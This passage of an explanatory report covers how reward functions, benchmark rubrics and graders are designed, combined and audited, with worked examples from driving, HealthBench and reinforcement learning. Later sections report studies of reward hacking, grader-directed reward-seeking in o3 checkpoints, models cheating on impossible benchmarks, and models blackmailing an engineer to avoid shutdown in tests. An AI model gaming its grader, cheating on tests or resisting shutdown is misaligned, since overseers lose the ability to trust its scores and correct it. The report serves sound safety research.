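Comparing totals and finding the break-even point are two of the paper's eight sanity checks. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a style of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, as well as for outcomes | 13 of 19 papers |
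| Order of preference | A trip that people agree is worse earns more | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | The break-even crash rate is higher than people would accept | All 9, including the racing game |
| Loopholes | The trained car repeats bad behaviour that the reward pays for | A racing car that always returns to the centre of the track |
| Missing attributes | The sum leaves out something people care about | Passengers' comfort |
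| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | A collision penalty plus a repair bill |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the trained car behaves acceptably | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or of the rules for a trip | 9 of 10 papers |

The seventh result explains much of the third. The teams were deciding how heavily to penalize crashes, but they judged each penalty by whether training produced a satisfactory driver.

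One way to choose weights deliberately is to express every outcome in money. Government agencies already do this for small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so removing a one-in-ten-million risk of death from a trip would be worth $1.16. Another way is to ask people to choose between outcomes. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, turn this into a search in which each answer rules out the weights inconsistent with it. If somebody thinks a crash is worse than 1,000 missed arrivals but not as bad as a million, ten more consistent answers would determine the number of missed arrivals equivalent to a crash to within 1%.

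Real people probably won't be that consistent about rare disasters. Good weights also can't make up for a poor proxy. For example, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration as a measure of collisions, but a car that brakes hard to avoid a child would score badly on it.

### How the choice of average changes the winner

A weighted sum fixes how much a gain on one test offsets a loss on another, whatever the system's scores. Other ways of combining scores let that tradeoff vary, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose one system scores 90 and 10 on two tests and another scores 48 on both. An equally weighted average ranks the first system higher, 50 to 48, while a geometric mean ranks the second higher, 48 to 30.

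| Method | 90 and 10 | 48 and 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (half the sum) | 50 | 48 |
| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 30 | 48 |
| Harmonic mean (2 divided by the sum of 1/score) | 18 | 48 |
| Lower of the two scores | 10 | 48 |

Under the geometric mean, doubling either score raises the result by the same amount. One more point on the first system's weak test therefore raises its mean as much as about nine more points on its strong one. For the second system, a point on either test has the same effect.

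The right method depends on how people will use the system. If half of a customer's requests resemble the first test and half the second, the uneven system will handle 50 in 100 and the even one 48, so the arithmetic mean ranks them correctly. If every job needs both skills, and success at one doesn't affect success at the other, the uneven system will finish 9% of jobs and the even one 23%. The geometric mean ranks them correctly in this case because it orders systems by the product of their scores.

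The arithmetic mean also depends on the tests' scales. If the first test were marked out of 50, one system would score 45 and 10, the even system would score 24 and 48, and the even system would have the higher mean, 36 to 27.5. This change of scale would reduce both systems' geometric means by the same factor, so their order would stay the same.

Averaging can also hide differences within a single measurement. Knox and colleagues imagine one ride service that always drops passengers halfway and another that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both average 50% progress to the destination, but most commuters would much prefer the second.

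### HealthBench and rubric points

Scoring open-ended answers with rubrics involves the same choices. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 262 doctors wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. For example, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. A reply's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the largest total it could have earned.

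Suppose a reply to a question about a missed warfarin dose can earn 8, 7 and 5 points on three criteria, and loses 8 points if it recommends a double dose. A safe reply that meets only the second and third criteria scores 12/20, or 60%. A reply that meets all three but also recommends a double dose scores (20 − 8)/20, also 60%.

The denominator is a design choice too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also scores HealthBench with a method that credits avoided penalties. Under that method, both warfarin replies would get 20/28, or 71%, and a blank reply would get 29% instead of zero.

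A language model, GPT-4.1, grades whether a reply meets each criterion. Agnoli and colleagues repeated OpenAI's check of this grader on 3,000 examples, using macro-F1 to measure its agreement with doctors. For the verdict "met", F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the doctors also gave and the share of the doctors' "met" verdicts that the grader also gave. Macro-F1 averages this with the same figure for "not met". It was 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the doctors, and 0.681 among the doctors themselves.

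The model agrees with doctors about as well as doctors agree among themselves, but another grader with similar agreement can still give different scores. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-31B agreed with doctors nearly as well, at 0.698. On the full benchmark, it scored one of OpenAI's models 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported, but 6.4 points lower on the part that uses only consensus criteria, which doctors had agreed on. The agreement test covered only consensus criteria, so it couldn't detect that Gemma was more lenient on criteria written for a single conversation.

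Agnoli and colleagues used the rubrics to grade the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points, and most of the points they lost for accuracy were for missing content. But where doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the summaries made one. For somebody deciding whether to trust the summaries, that rate is more important than the overall score.

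Length also affects the total, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. *InclusionMed* (2026) therefore uses the length-adjusted score from HealthBench Professional, a 525-case successor to HealthBench.

### When minor points buy back a major one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the effect of training a small model on a weighted sum of medical criteria. The model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on consensus criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria measure whether a reply makes the right decision for the patient. In the weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can add as many points as the decision to send somebody to hospital, and it is much easier to produce. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' consensus criteria for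 the case.

The researchers then kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how they combined them:

| How the criteria became a reward | Score on consensus criteria |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with other weights | 25.3 |
| Credit for a group only if all its criteria hold | 34.9 |
| One overall mark for the whole list | 36.7 |

Changing the weights didn't help, but dropping the fixed weight per criterion recovered more than a third of the loss. This is decent evidence that the form of the sum matters, though the judge was another language model and no version matched the untrained model. Scoring groups of criteria all-or-nothing also did no better than giving a single overall mark, so strictness doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

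Zheng and colleagues add a threshold instead. Each case in their Chinese medical benchmark has 30 equally weighted criteria. A reply that meets s of them scores zero if s is below 10, and (s − 9)/21 otherwise. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria but scored only 32.9%. The formula would have given 31.6% even if every reply had met exactly 52.1% of its criteria, well above the threshold. So the gap can't show that many replies collect scattered points without reaching the threshold, which is how Zheng and colleagues interpret such gaps.

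The threshold came from doctors, whose written answers met an average of 10.2 criteria out of 30. GPT-5.2 met more than 15. The difference is more likely to come from the rubric rewarding thoroughness that doctors don't put in writing than from GPT-5.2 giving better advice.

### Can one number represent several values?

For some goals, good weights and a suitable formula may not exist. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them, and prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if those preferences meet five conditions.

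| Condition | Requirement | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Declining to rank justice against mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Fast route over cheap, cheap over scenic, scenic over fast |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better | Paying extra for certainty |
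| Continuity | If A beats B and B beats C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Accepting no extra risk of a death for any gain in convenience |
| Temporal indifference | Adding a step at the start has the same effect whatever follows, apart from a discount tied to that step | Minding a second hard stop more than the first |

The first four are the standard conditions of utility theory, and they guarantee a score for each complete history. The fifth allows a system to build that score one step at a time. If u is the value of a history h, and t is a step placed before it, then

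u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r is the reward for the step and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Without this condition a reward still exists, but calculating it may require a memory of everything that has happened.

Reasonable people break some of these conditions. In the Allais paradox, many people would take a certain $1 million over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people would take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million.

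In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object to completeness. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, they suggest that happiness and justice may be incomparable, and that a walk on the beach and a breakfast may have no common measure. Being incomparable is different from being equally good. Someone torn between careers in law and music would choose law for an extra $100 a year if the two were exactly equal, but usually the $100 doesn't settle the choice. A reward function cannot express incomparability, because any two totals are either equal or one is higher.

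The natural reply is that every decision trades values off anyway. A city that sets a speed limit accepts some deaths in return for shorter journeys, even if it refuses to discuss the tradeoff. On this view, writing down how much of one value is traded for another only exposes a choice already made and makes it easier to criticise.

An official may be unable to say how many saved minutes are worth one life, but will still set a speed limit, which implies a rate of exchange between the two. A city's decisions may not all imply the same rate, though, since it may spend ten times as much per life saved on its railways as on its roads. The argument that decisions imply a rate is therefore much stronger for reward functions than for evaluations, because only reward functions need a single number.

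### Separate scores and hard limits

Suppose taxi service A completes 99% of its 10 km trips and crashes once per 200,000 km, while service B completes 95% and crashes once per 800,000 km. With a reward of +10 for each completed trip and −100 for each crash, A averages about 9.90 points per trip and B about 9.50. B scores higher only if the penalty for a crash exceeds about 10,700 points, more than the reward for a thousand completed trips. Reporting the completion and crash rates separately lets a passenger and a regulator weigh them differently.

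However, separate scores often don't show which system is best overall. If two systems are equally likely to lead on each of several unrelated measures, the chance that either leads on all of them is 50% with two measures, 6% with five and 0.2% with ten. Readers then have to weigh the measures themselves, and many will probably just look at the first column. Developers can also postpone the choice. Knox and colleagues describe methods that train a range of driving policies and select one later, for example when fuel prices change, but somebody must still set the weights before a car goes on the road.

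A hard limit rules out some trade-offs. If the regulator bans any service that crashes more than once per 500,000 km, only B may operate, however many trips A completes. *GAPS* (2025), a medical benchmark, applies such a limit by setting its weighted score to zero after any critical safety error. If recommending a double dose of warfarin counts as such an error, the dangerous reply in the earlier example drops from 60% to zero, while the safe reply stays at 60%.

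Limits also imply exchange rates between measurements, and these are extreme. Service A would gain nothing by improving from 200,000 km to 490,000 km, and Service B gains nothing by improving further. A limit of zero crashes could be met only by keeping every car parked. Limits also make the grader's mistakes more serious, since one false report of a critical error makes an otherwise good reply fail.

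*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) reports a weighted total and records critical failures separately. It also reports that recalculating the total with equal weights barely changed the gap between the systems, from 0.103 to 0.109 on a two-point scale. The original weights were already almost equal, so a small change was to be expected. Recalculating the ranking under several plausible sets of weights would be much more informative for a benchmark like HealthBench, where one criterion can count ten times as much as another.

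## Using the score as a training reward

If a company uses a flawed score to choose between two finished chatbots, the worst outcome is that it picks the wrong one. Training on the score is riskier because each round makes the highest-scoring kinds of answer more common, including those the grader overrates. Since training changes the mix of answers, the grader's error rate measured beforehand may no longer apply.

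### Errors that fall evenly

Suppose a grader passes a fraction a of bad answers (the false-accept rate) and fails a fraction b of good ones (the false-reject rate). If a share q of all answers are good, the observed pass rate is p = a + (1 − a − b)q. If the error rates are the same for every kind of answer, each good answer passes with probability 1 − b and each bad one with probability a. Good answers then earn more reward on average as long as a + b is below 1, so training on a noisy grader still pushes the model in the right direction.

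Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how hard it pushes under group relative policy optimisation, the method that compares several answers to one problem. The method divides rewards by their standard deviation, so a good answer's average advantage over a bad one is

(1 − a − b) / √(p(1 − p))

For a model that is right half the time, a perfect grader gives an advantage of 2. At the error rates Gupta and Joshi measured, their rule-based checker gives 1.80 and their language-model grader gives 1.02, so training with the language-model grader starts at about half speed but moves toward the same result. If the error rates a and b add up to 1, the advantage is zero and the model drifts. If they add up to more than 1, wrong answers gradually replace correct ones.

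To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Python problems and corrupted the rewards at random. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when a + b was below 1 and fell when it was above 1, as the formula predicts.

Their equations also show that false rejects do more damage late in training. Once nearly all answers are good, the grader has few bad ones to pass by mistake but many good ones to fail. Cutting the remaining share of bad answers to a tenth then multiplies the total training time by about ten if the grader makes false rejects, and by about three if it makes none. No grader helps with a problem the model never solves, because training has no good answer to make more likely.

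These results are fairly reassuring, but they assume that the grader errs at random, with a fixed probability. Rad and colleagues note that AI-generated labels can have systematic biases, and a model can learn to exploit them.

### Errors that depend on the answer

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to history questions. Good answers make up 60% and pass 90% of the time. Ordinary mistakes make up 38% and pass 20% of the time. The other 2% are wrong answers padded with invented references, which pass 95% of the time. Overall, the grader passes 24% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones, so 1 − a − b is 0.66, well above zero.

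Suppose each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by that kind's pass rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. This is roughly what happens when a developer keeps the answers that pass and trains the model to imitate them.

| Round | Good answers | False-accept rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 24% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 96% | 92% | 90.1% |
| 60 | 54% | 95% | 92.3% |
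| 150 | 1% | 95% | 95.0% |

For the first four rounds, training mostly removes ordinary mistakes. By then, almost all the remaining bad answers are padded, and a + b exceeds 1. Further training makes the model worse, even though the score keeps rising.

If the grader had passed 24% of every kind of bad answer, the share of good answers would have approached 100% and the score would have levelled off at 90%. A score of 92% is therefore suspicious, but it isn't proof that the model learned to write bad answers that the grader passes more often, because training can also teach a model to write good answers in a form that the grader fails less often.

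This happened with Lyu's boxed answers, which accounted for about two thirds of the gain that a box-only parser measured. Suppose a model gives eight correct answers to a problem but boxes only four. The rewards average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the normalized rewards are +1 for the boxed answers and −1 for the others, as if four of the answers had been wrong. The strict parser teaches the model formatting and nothing about mathematics. With a parser that accepts both forms, all eight answers get the same reward and the problem has no effect on training.

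Learning to draw a box does little harm, but exploiting a weighted sum can do more. The medical model's HealthBench score rose during training while its score on the doctors' consensus criteria halved. Even a perfect grader doesn't help if the formula that turns its grades into a reward is wrong. For example, some rewards for calibrated confidence taught models to fail on purpose.

### Hints along the way

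Sometimes the grader is accurate, but success is so rare that the system has no successes to learn from. A delivery robot that moves at random may never reach the door, and then every attempt earns zero. Designers often respond by adding rewards for progress, such as a point for each step towards the door, which researchers call shaping.

Suppose the robot starts five steps from the door, has 100 steps, and earns 10 points for arriving. The table shows its total reward under four schemes.

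| Behaviour | No hints | +1 for each step closer | Also −1 for each step away | Also returns its hint points at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the door | 10 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Paces back and forth for 100 steps | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops one step short | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

With the simplest hint, pacing earns more than three times as much reward as delivering the package. Penalizing steps away fixes that but still rewards the robot for stopping short. In the last column, the hints cancel out, so the totals are the same as without them.

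Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this works in general. The designer picks a function Φ, called a potential, that says how promising each situation is. Moving from situation s to s′ then earns the hint

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Without a discount (γ = 1), the hints from one attempt add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start, because every value in between is added once and subtracted once. If Φ is zero at every ending, all attempts from the same start get the same total in hints, so the best behaviour stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: a hint of any other form changes the best behaviour in some environment.

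The requirement about endings is easy to miss. Under the CARLA driving reward, a crashed car outscores a parked one because it keeps its points for progress. If the reward subtracted those points at the end of every trip, crashing would score lower than parking, even with CARLA's tiny crash penalty. The designer would then need a separate reward for arriving, since successful trips would lose their progress points too.

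Potential-based hints help training methods that learn from individual steps, because they provide information long before the robot reaches the door. But they add the same amount to the total for every attempt, so they don't help methods that only compare those totals.

### What experts write in practice

Designers rarely use hints with this guarantee. Knox and colleagues found unsafe shaping in most of the driving papers they reviewed. But driving is complicated, and experts might do better on a simpler task.

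*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps and should spend as many as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct one gives 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise.

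Thirty reinforcement learning experts each chose a reward, a training algorithm and its settings to train the best agent they could. For 53% of them, the behaviour that earned the highest total reward wasn't the behaviour they wanted.

Booth and colleagues trace many of these failures to experts misunderstanding how the algorithm uses rewards. The experts tended to grade how good each situation was compared with the others, but the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Suppose an expert gives −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry, and 1 for not being hungry. These grades rank the situations sensibly, but if food and water are six steps apart, an agent can score higher by never eating than by alternating between food and water. An agent that alternates eats for about ten steps, walks six steps to the water while hungry and thirsty, then drinks and walks six steps back while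 only hungry. That earns 10 − 6 + 3.5 = 7.5 points in 23 steps, or 0.33 per step, and less if it gets thirsty again on the way back. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is thirsty about a tenth of the time, so it earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35 per step.

Small differences in reward can avoid this problem. In a version of the task without a time limit, Singh, Lewis and Barto found in 2009 that the best-performing reward gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. Drinking slightly improves the agent's reward, but it still loses points while standing at the water.

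Trial and error can also tie a reward to one training set-up. In the same experiment, 68% of the experts wrote rewards overfit to their own algorithm or settings, meaning that another reward would have worked better across a wider range of algorithms and settings. Booth and colleagues had also ranked thousands of rewards for the grid task by how well the trained agents did. When they changed the algorithm, the learning rate or the discount, the new ranking was largely unrelated to the old one. Comparing a new algorithm with an older one is therefore unfair if both use a reward tuned to the new one.

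A study of thirty people on one toy task can't show how often professional teams make such mistakes. But the experts had to choose only four numbers, and a correct answer was available, so more complicated rewards are unlikely to be safer. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

### Why no proxy is completely safe

If careful experts get four numbers wrong, it would help to know which proxies are safe to optimise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a strict definition. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies such that the proxy prefers the first and the true reward prefers the second. With J for expected return, this means

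J_proxy(π₁) > J_proxy(π₂) and J_true(π₁) < J_true(π₂)

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values more. If it gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen, it never scores one set of clean rooms above another that the owner values more.

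That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. The first scores higher on the two-room proxy, 0.5 to 0.4, but the owner prefers the second, 1.4 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if changing the policy to raise the proxy never lowers the true reward. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

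The argument is simplest for policies that can flip a coin at the start and then stick to the result. If the true reward and the proxy never rank two policies in opposite orders, some policy is best on both and some policy is worst on both. Choosing between these two with different odds gives a scale from worst to best. Any other policy, π, matches some point on the scale according to the true reward and some point according to the proxy. If those points differ, a mixture halfway between them beats π on one reward and loses to it on the other, which makes the proxy hackable. An unhackable proxy must therefore place every policy at the same point as the true reward, so it isn't a simplification. The same result holds for policies that can't remember their first coin flip, though the proof takes more work. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't avoid the result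 either.

The theorem is less serious in practice than it sounds, because a single reversal makes a proxy hackable, even if the reversal is tiny and training would never come near it. If the robot has only a finite list of policies to choose from, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. Skalse and colleagues also concede that a hackable proxy might be safe under limited optimisation. In an earlier experiment they cite, Pan and colleagues trained systems on deliberately flawed proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

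### Why limited training can help

In the history example, stopping at round 4 would have left the model with 96% good answers. The proxy was hackable from the start, but ordinary mistakes were common and training removed them quickly, while padded answers were rare and took many rounds to spread. Developers use this delay when they stop training early or penalise a model for moving too far from where it started, but they can't tell from the score alone when to stop.

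The same idea applies to a system's capability. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study rewards that depend only on outcomes, such as a power grid with few outages. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the grid's software. It can hardly do serious damage by acting at random, because even getting a code change accepted takes skill. But an extremely skilled agent will find whatever state of the world maximises its imperfect reward, and that state may be terrible for everybody else. Under the conditions of their proof, a designer would need to supply an impractical amount of information to make such a reward safe, while limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives safe and valuable results.

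The agent in this argument knows its environment and always finds the policy with the highest expected reward, which no real system does. The argument also assumes that nearly all outcomes far from the present one are close to worthless, and anyone who doubts this needn't accept the conclusion. But the argument explains why most reward hacking so far has been harmless and why that harmlessness is weak evidence about much stronger systems.

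### Means mistaken for ends

A common flaw in reward functions is rewarding a means to a goal as if it were valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state model to show how much harm this can do.

A hypothetical laboratory robot waits about 100 days for each sample. When a sample arrives, the robot loses 1 point for spending a day preparing it, and the next day it gets a result worth 100 points. Then it waits again. A robot that works as intended earns 99 points every 102 days, or 0.97 a day.

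Suppose the designer wants to encourage preparation and gives 5 points for each day of it. The intended cycle earns 105 points in 102 days, or 1.03 a day, but a robot that keeps preparing the same sample earns 5 points every day. It never produces a result, and its true reward is −1 a day, the worst possible. Any bonus above about 1 point a day makes repeated preparation score higher than the intended cycle, even though a result is worth 100 points.

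The model is so sensitive because the robot can't reach the valuable state often and can stay indefinitely in a state that is useful but has no value of its own. Marklund and colleagues prove that in such a model, rewarding means even slightly leads to the worst outcome, provided the final reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

A potential-based hint would avoid this problem by rewarding progress towards a result. The robot would receive the hint once, when preparation began, and nothing for each further day spent preparing.

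Rewards learned from human choices can contain the same mistake even if nobody writes it down. Suppose people watch pairs of short clips that start in the same situation and say which they prefer. They will favour a clip that ends with a prepared sample over one that ends with an idle robot, because they expect a result to follow. The standard method assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip, so it learns to reward preparation itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data on one-step clips, the learned reward equals the long-term value of each situation plus a constant. In their model, this reward again produces the worst outcome. With longer clips, the method learns a blend of reward and value.

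Real people may not judge clips this way, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real rewards won't fit their exact definition of the mistake. But a person's choice can still be ambiguous. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream because she wants to be healthy. An assistant that concludes she likes the taste will cook more vegetables, while one that understands her reason will look for healthier ice cream.

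### Reading a reward as evidence

One response to all these mistakes is to build systems that don't treat the written reward as an exact statement of the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating it as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind.

In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests the reward in places that have only dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which the reward doesn't account for. A robot that optimizes the reward as written will drive through the lava if that is the shortest route.

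The proposed robot starts with a range of possible true rewards and asks how likely the designer would have been to write this reward under each of them. The model assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour it produces in the test settings)

where a larger β means more trust in the designer's skill. A true reward under which the robot should prefer grass gets a low probability, because the written reward would then have produced bad behaviour in the tests. A true reward under which lava is terrible is exactly as likely to lead to the written reward as one under which lava is harmless, because the tests contained no lava. The written reward is therefore informative about grass but not about lava.

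Suppose the robot thinks lava is equally likely to be harmless or to lose it 100 points, and a shortcut through the lava gains it 5 points. The shortcut is then worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (5 − 100) = −45 points on average, so the robot goes round, as it would even if it put the chance of harm at only 6%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make their robot even more cautious by having it plan for unfavourable possibilities. In grid experiments, it avoided lava far better than the literal robot, even when its sensors had no category for lava and it had to rely on raw readings.

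For the method to work, the robot must know where the designer tested the reward, and its list of possible rewards must include something close to the true one. Calculating the probabilities exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written, so the researchers approximated them. A robot that avoids everything new will also refuse to cross harmless snow. Still, the method's assumption about designers looks right. Booth and colleagues regard their study as support for it, because their experts' rewards made more sense as clues to the task than as specifications of it.

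### Models that aim at the grader

A system can work out what the grader will reward instead of what the designer meant. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking, defined as how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward hacking, by contrast, is defined by what the model does. A model can stumble on a reward hack without any notion of a grader, and a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

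That makes reward-seeking hard to detect. Telling a model that its grader prefers bad behaviour doesn't work well, because the model may not believe it or may recognise that it is being tested. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, instead trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the second copy's, these preferences are swapped. If each copy then follows its own grader, the model is seeking reward.

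They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised its supervisor that it will be honest and can finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
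| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Højmark and colleagues have some evidence that this isn't just because later versions absorb the documents better. It comes from 14 coding tests in which the documents described style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided more with the grader against other authorities, but when neither authority was a grader, the effect of the documents changed little. The size of the trend varied from test to test.

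Training that rewarded cheating made the model's behaviour depend much more on its beliefs about the grader. Instilling such beliefs in gpt-oss-120b, an open model, shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points on average. In a version that had learned to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points.

These were unfinished models, so the results don't show how the released o3 behaves. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. That was a course project, and Olmo 3 was trained differently, so it doesn't refute the result for o3, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

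Where reward-seeking does arise, it will be hard to train away. Developers usually remove an unwanted behaviour by adding training cases that penalise it. But a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards loses no points in any of these cases, so training doesn't correct its reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues worry that alignment training would then mostly teach the model which behaviour gets rewarded in which setting.

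Adding more varied cases might even make things worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, such as seeking reward. Intuitively, a habit suited to one environment in 100 gets practice in only 1% of the training, while working out what the grader rewards gets practice in all of it.

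*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training environments must be for it to become dominant, but enough variety makes it dominant even when it starts out rare. The boundary is nearly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales, so making reward-seeking ten times rarer multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. We don't yet know whether real training runs follow this line. If they do, developers face a tradeoff, because variety favors reward-seeking but is also the best-known protection against narrow tricks that work in a single environment.

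Training a model on cases close to a test can raise its score without improving its behaviour more broadly. Anthropic had found that models across the industry sometimes misbehaved when tested on fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training older Claude models directly on similar cases improved their test scores but not their results on separate audits of their behaviour. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas, a quite different task, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

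The models trained on test-like cases may not have been reward-seekers. They may just have learned how to behave in one kind of story, an ordinary failure to generalise. Either kind of model could score as well on the test as one whose values had improved, so without the audits the direct method would have looked like a success.

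## Auditing and documenting a score

Anthropic's audits examined how its models behaved. Anyone who relies on a score can also audit the score. The auditor first measures how often the grader is wrong and corrects the score, then checks how much the result depends on other choices.

### Outputs of known quality

The easiest check is to give the grader outputs whose quality the auditor already knows. For the milk problem in GSM8K, good outputs could include the right answer written as "616", "$616" and "616.00". Bad ones could include a blank reply, a wrong number, and a page of confident reasoning that never reaches an answer. For a coding task, the auditor can submit the human patch and a patch that changes nothing. A grader that gets these wrong needs repair before the audit continues.

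One version of this check uses impossible tasks. NIST, the US standards institute, describes how researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, so that any pass indicated cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

This step can reveal a fault but not how common it is, because the auditor chose the outputs.

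### Regrading passes and failures

To measure the grader's error rates, people have to regrade a random sample of real outputs. They shouldn't see the grader's verdicts, because people who know an answer passed tend to look for reasons to agree. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls for this comparison with human judgement wherever a program or a model does the scoring. The guidance comes from institutes in nine countries and the EU, working together as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

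Suppose a grader passes 700 of 1,000 outputs, and reviewers regrade 150 of the passes and 150 of the failures.

| Grader's mistake | In the sample | Scaled up to all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed a bad output | 10 of 150 passes | 47 of 700 |
| Failed a good output | 17 of 150 failures | 34 of 300 |

The 1,000 outputs therefore include about 653 + 34 = 687 good ones and 313 bad ones. The false-accept rate is 47/313, or 15%, and the false-reject rate is 34/687, or 5%.

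The scaling is easy to forget. Failures make up half of the sample but only 30% of the outputs, so the raw counts give a false-accept rate of 7% and a false-reject rate of 11%. Correcting the score with those rates would move it from 70% to 77%, which is further from the truth than the original 70%.

Auditing only the failures is a more common mistake, probably because developers complain about good answers that failed and rarely about bad ones that passed. In this example, such an audit would find the 34 false rejects, miss all 47 false accepts, and raise the score to 73.4% when the true figure is 68.7%. OpenAI's first coding audit made the same mistake. False accepts often outnumber false rejects. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, they made up 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors.

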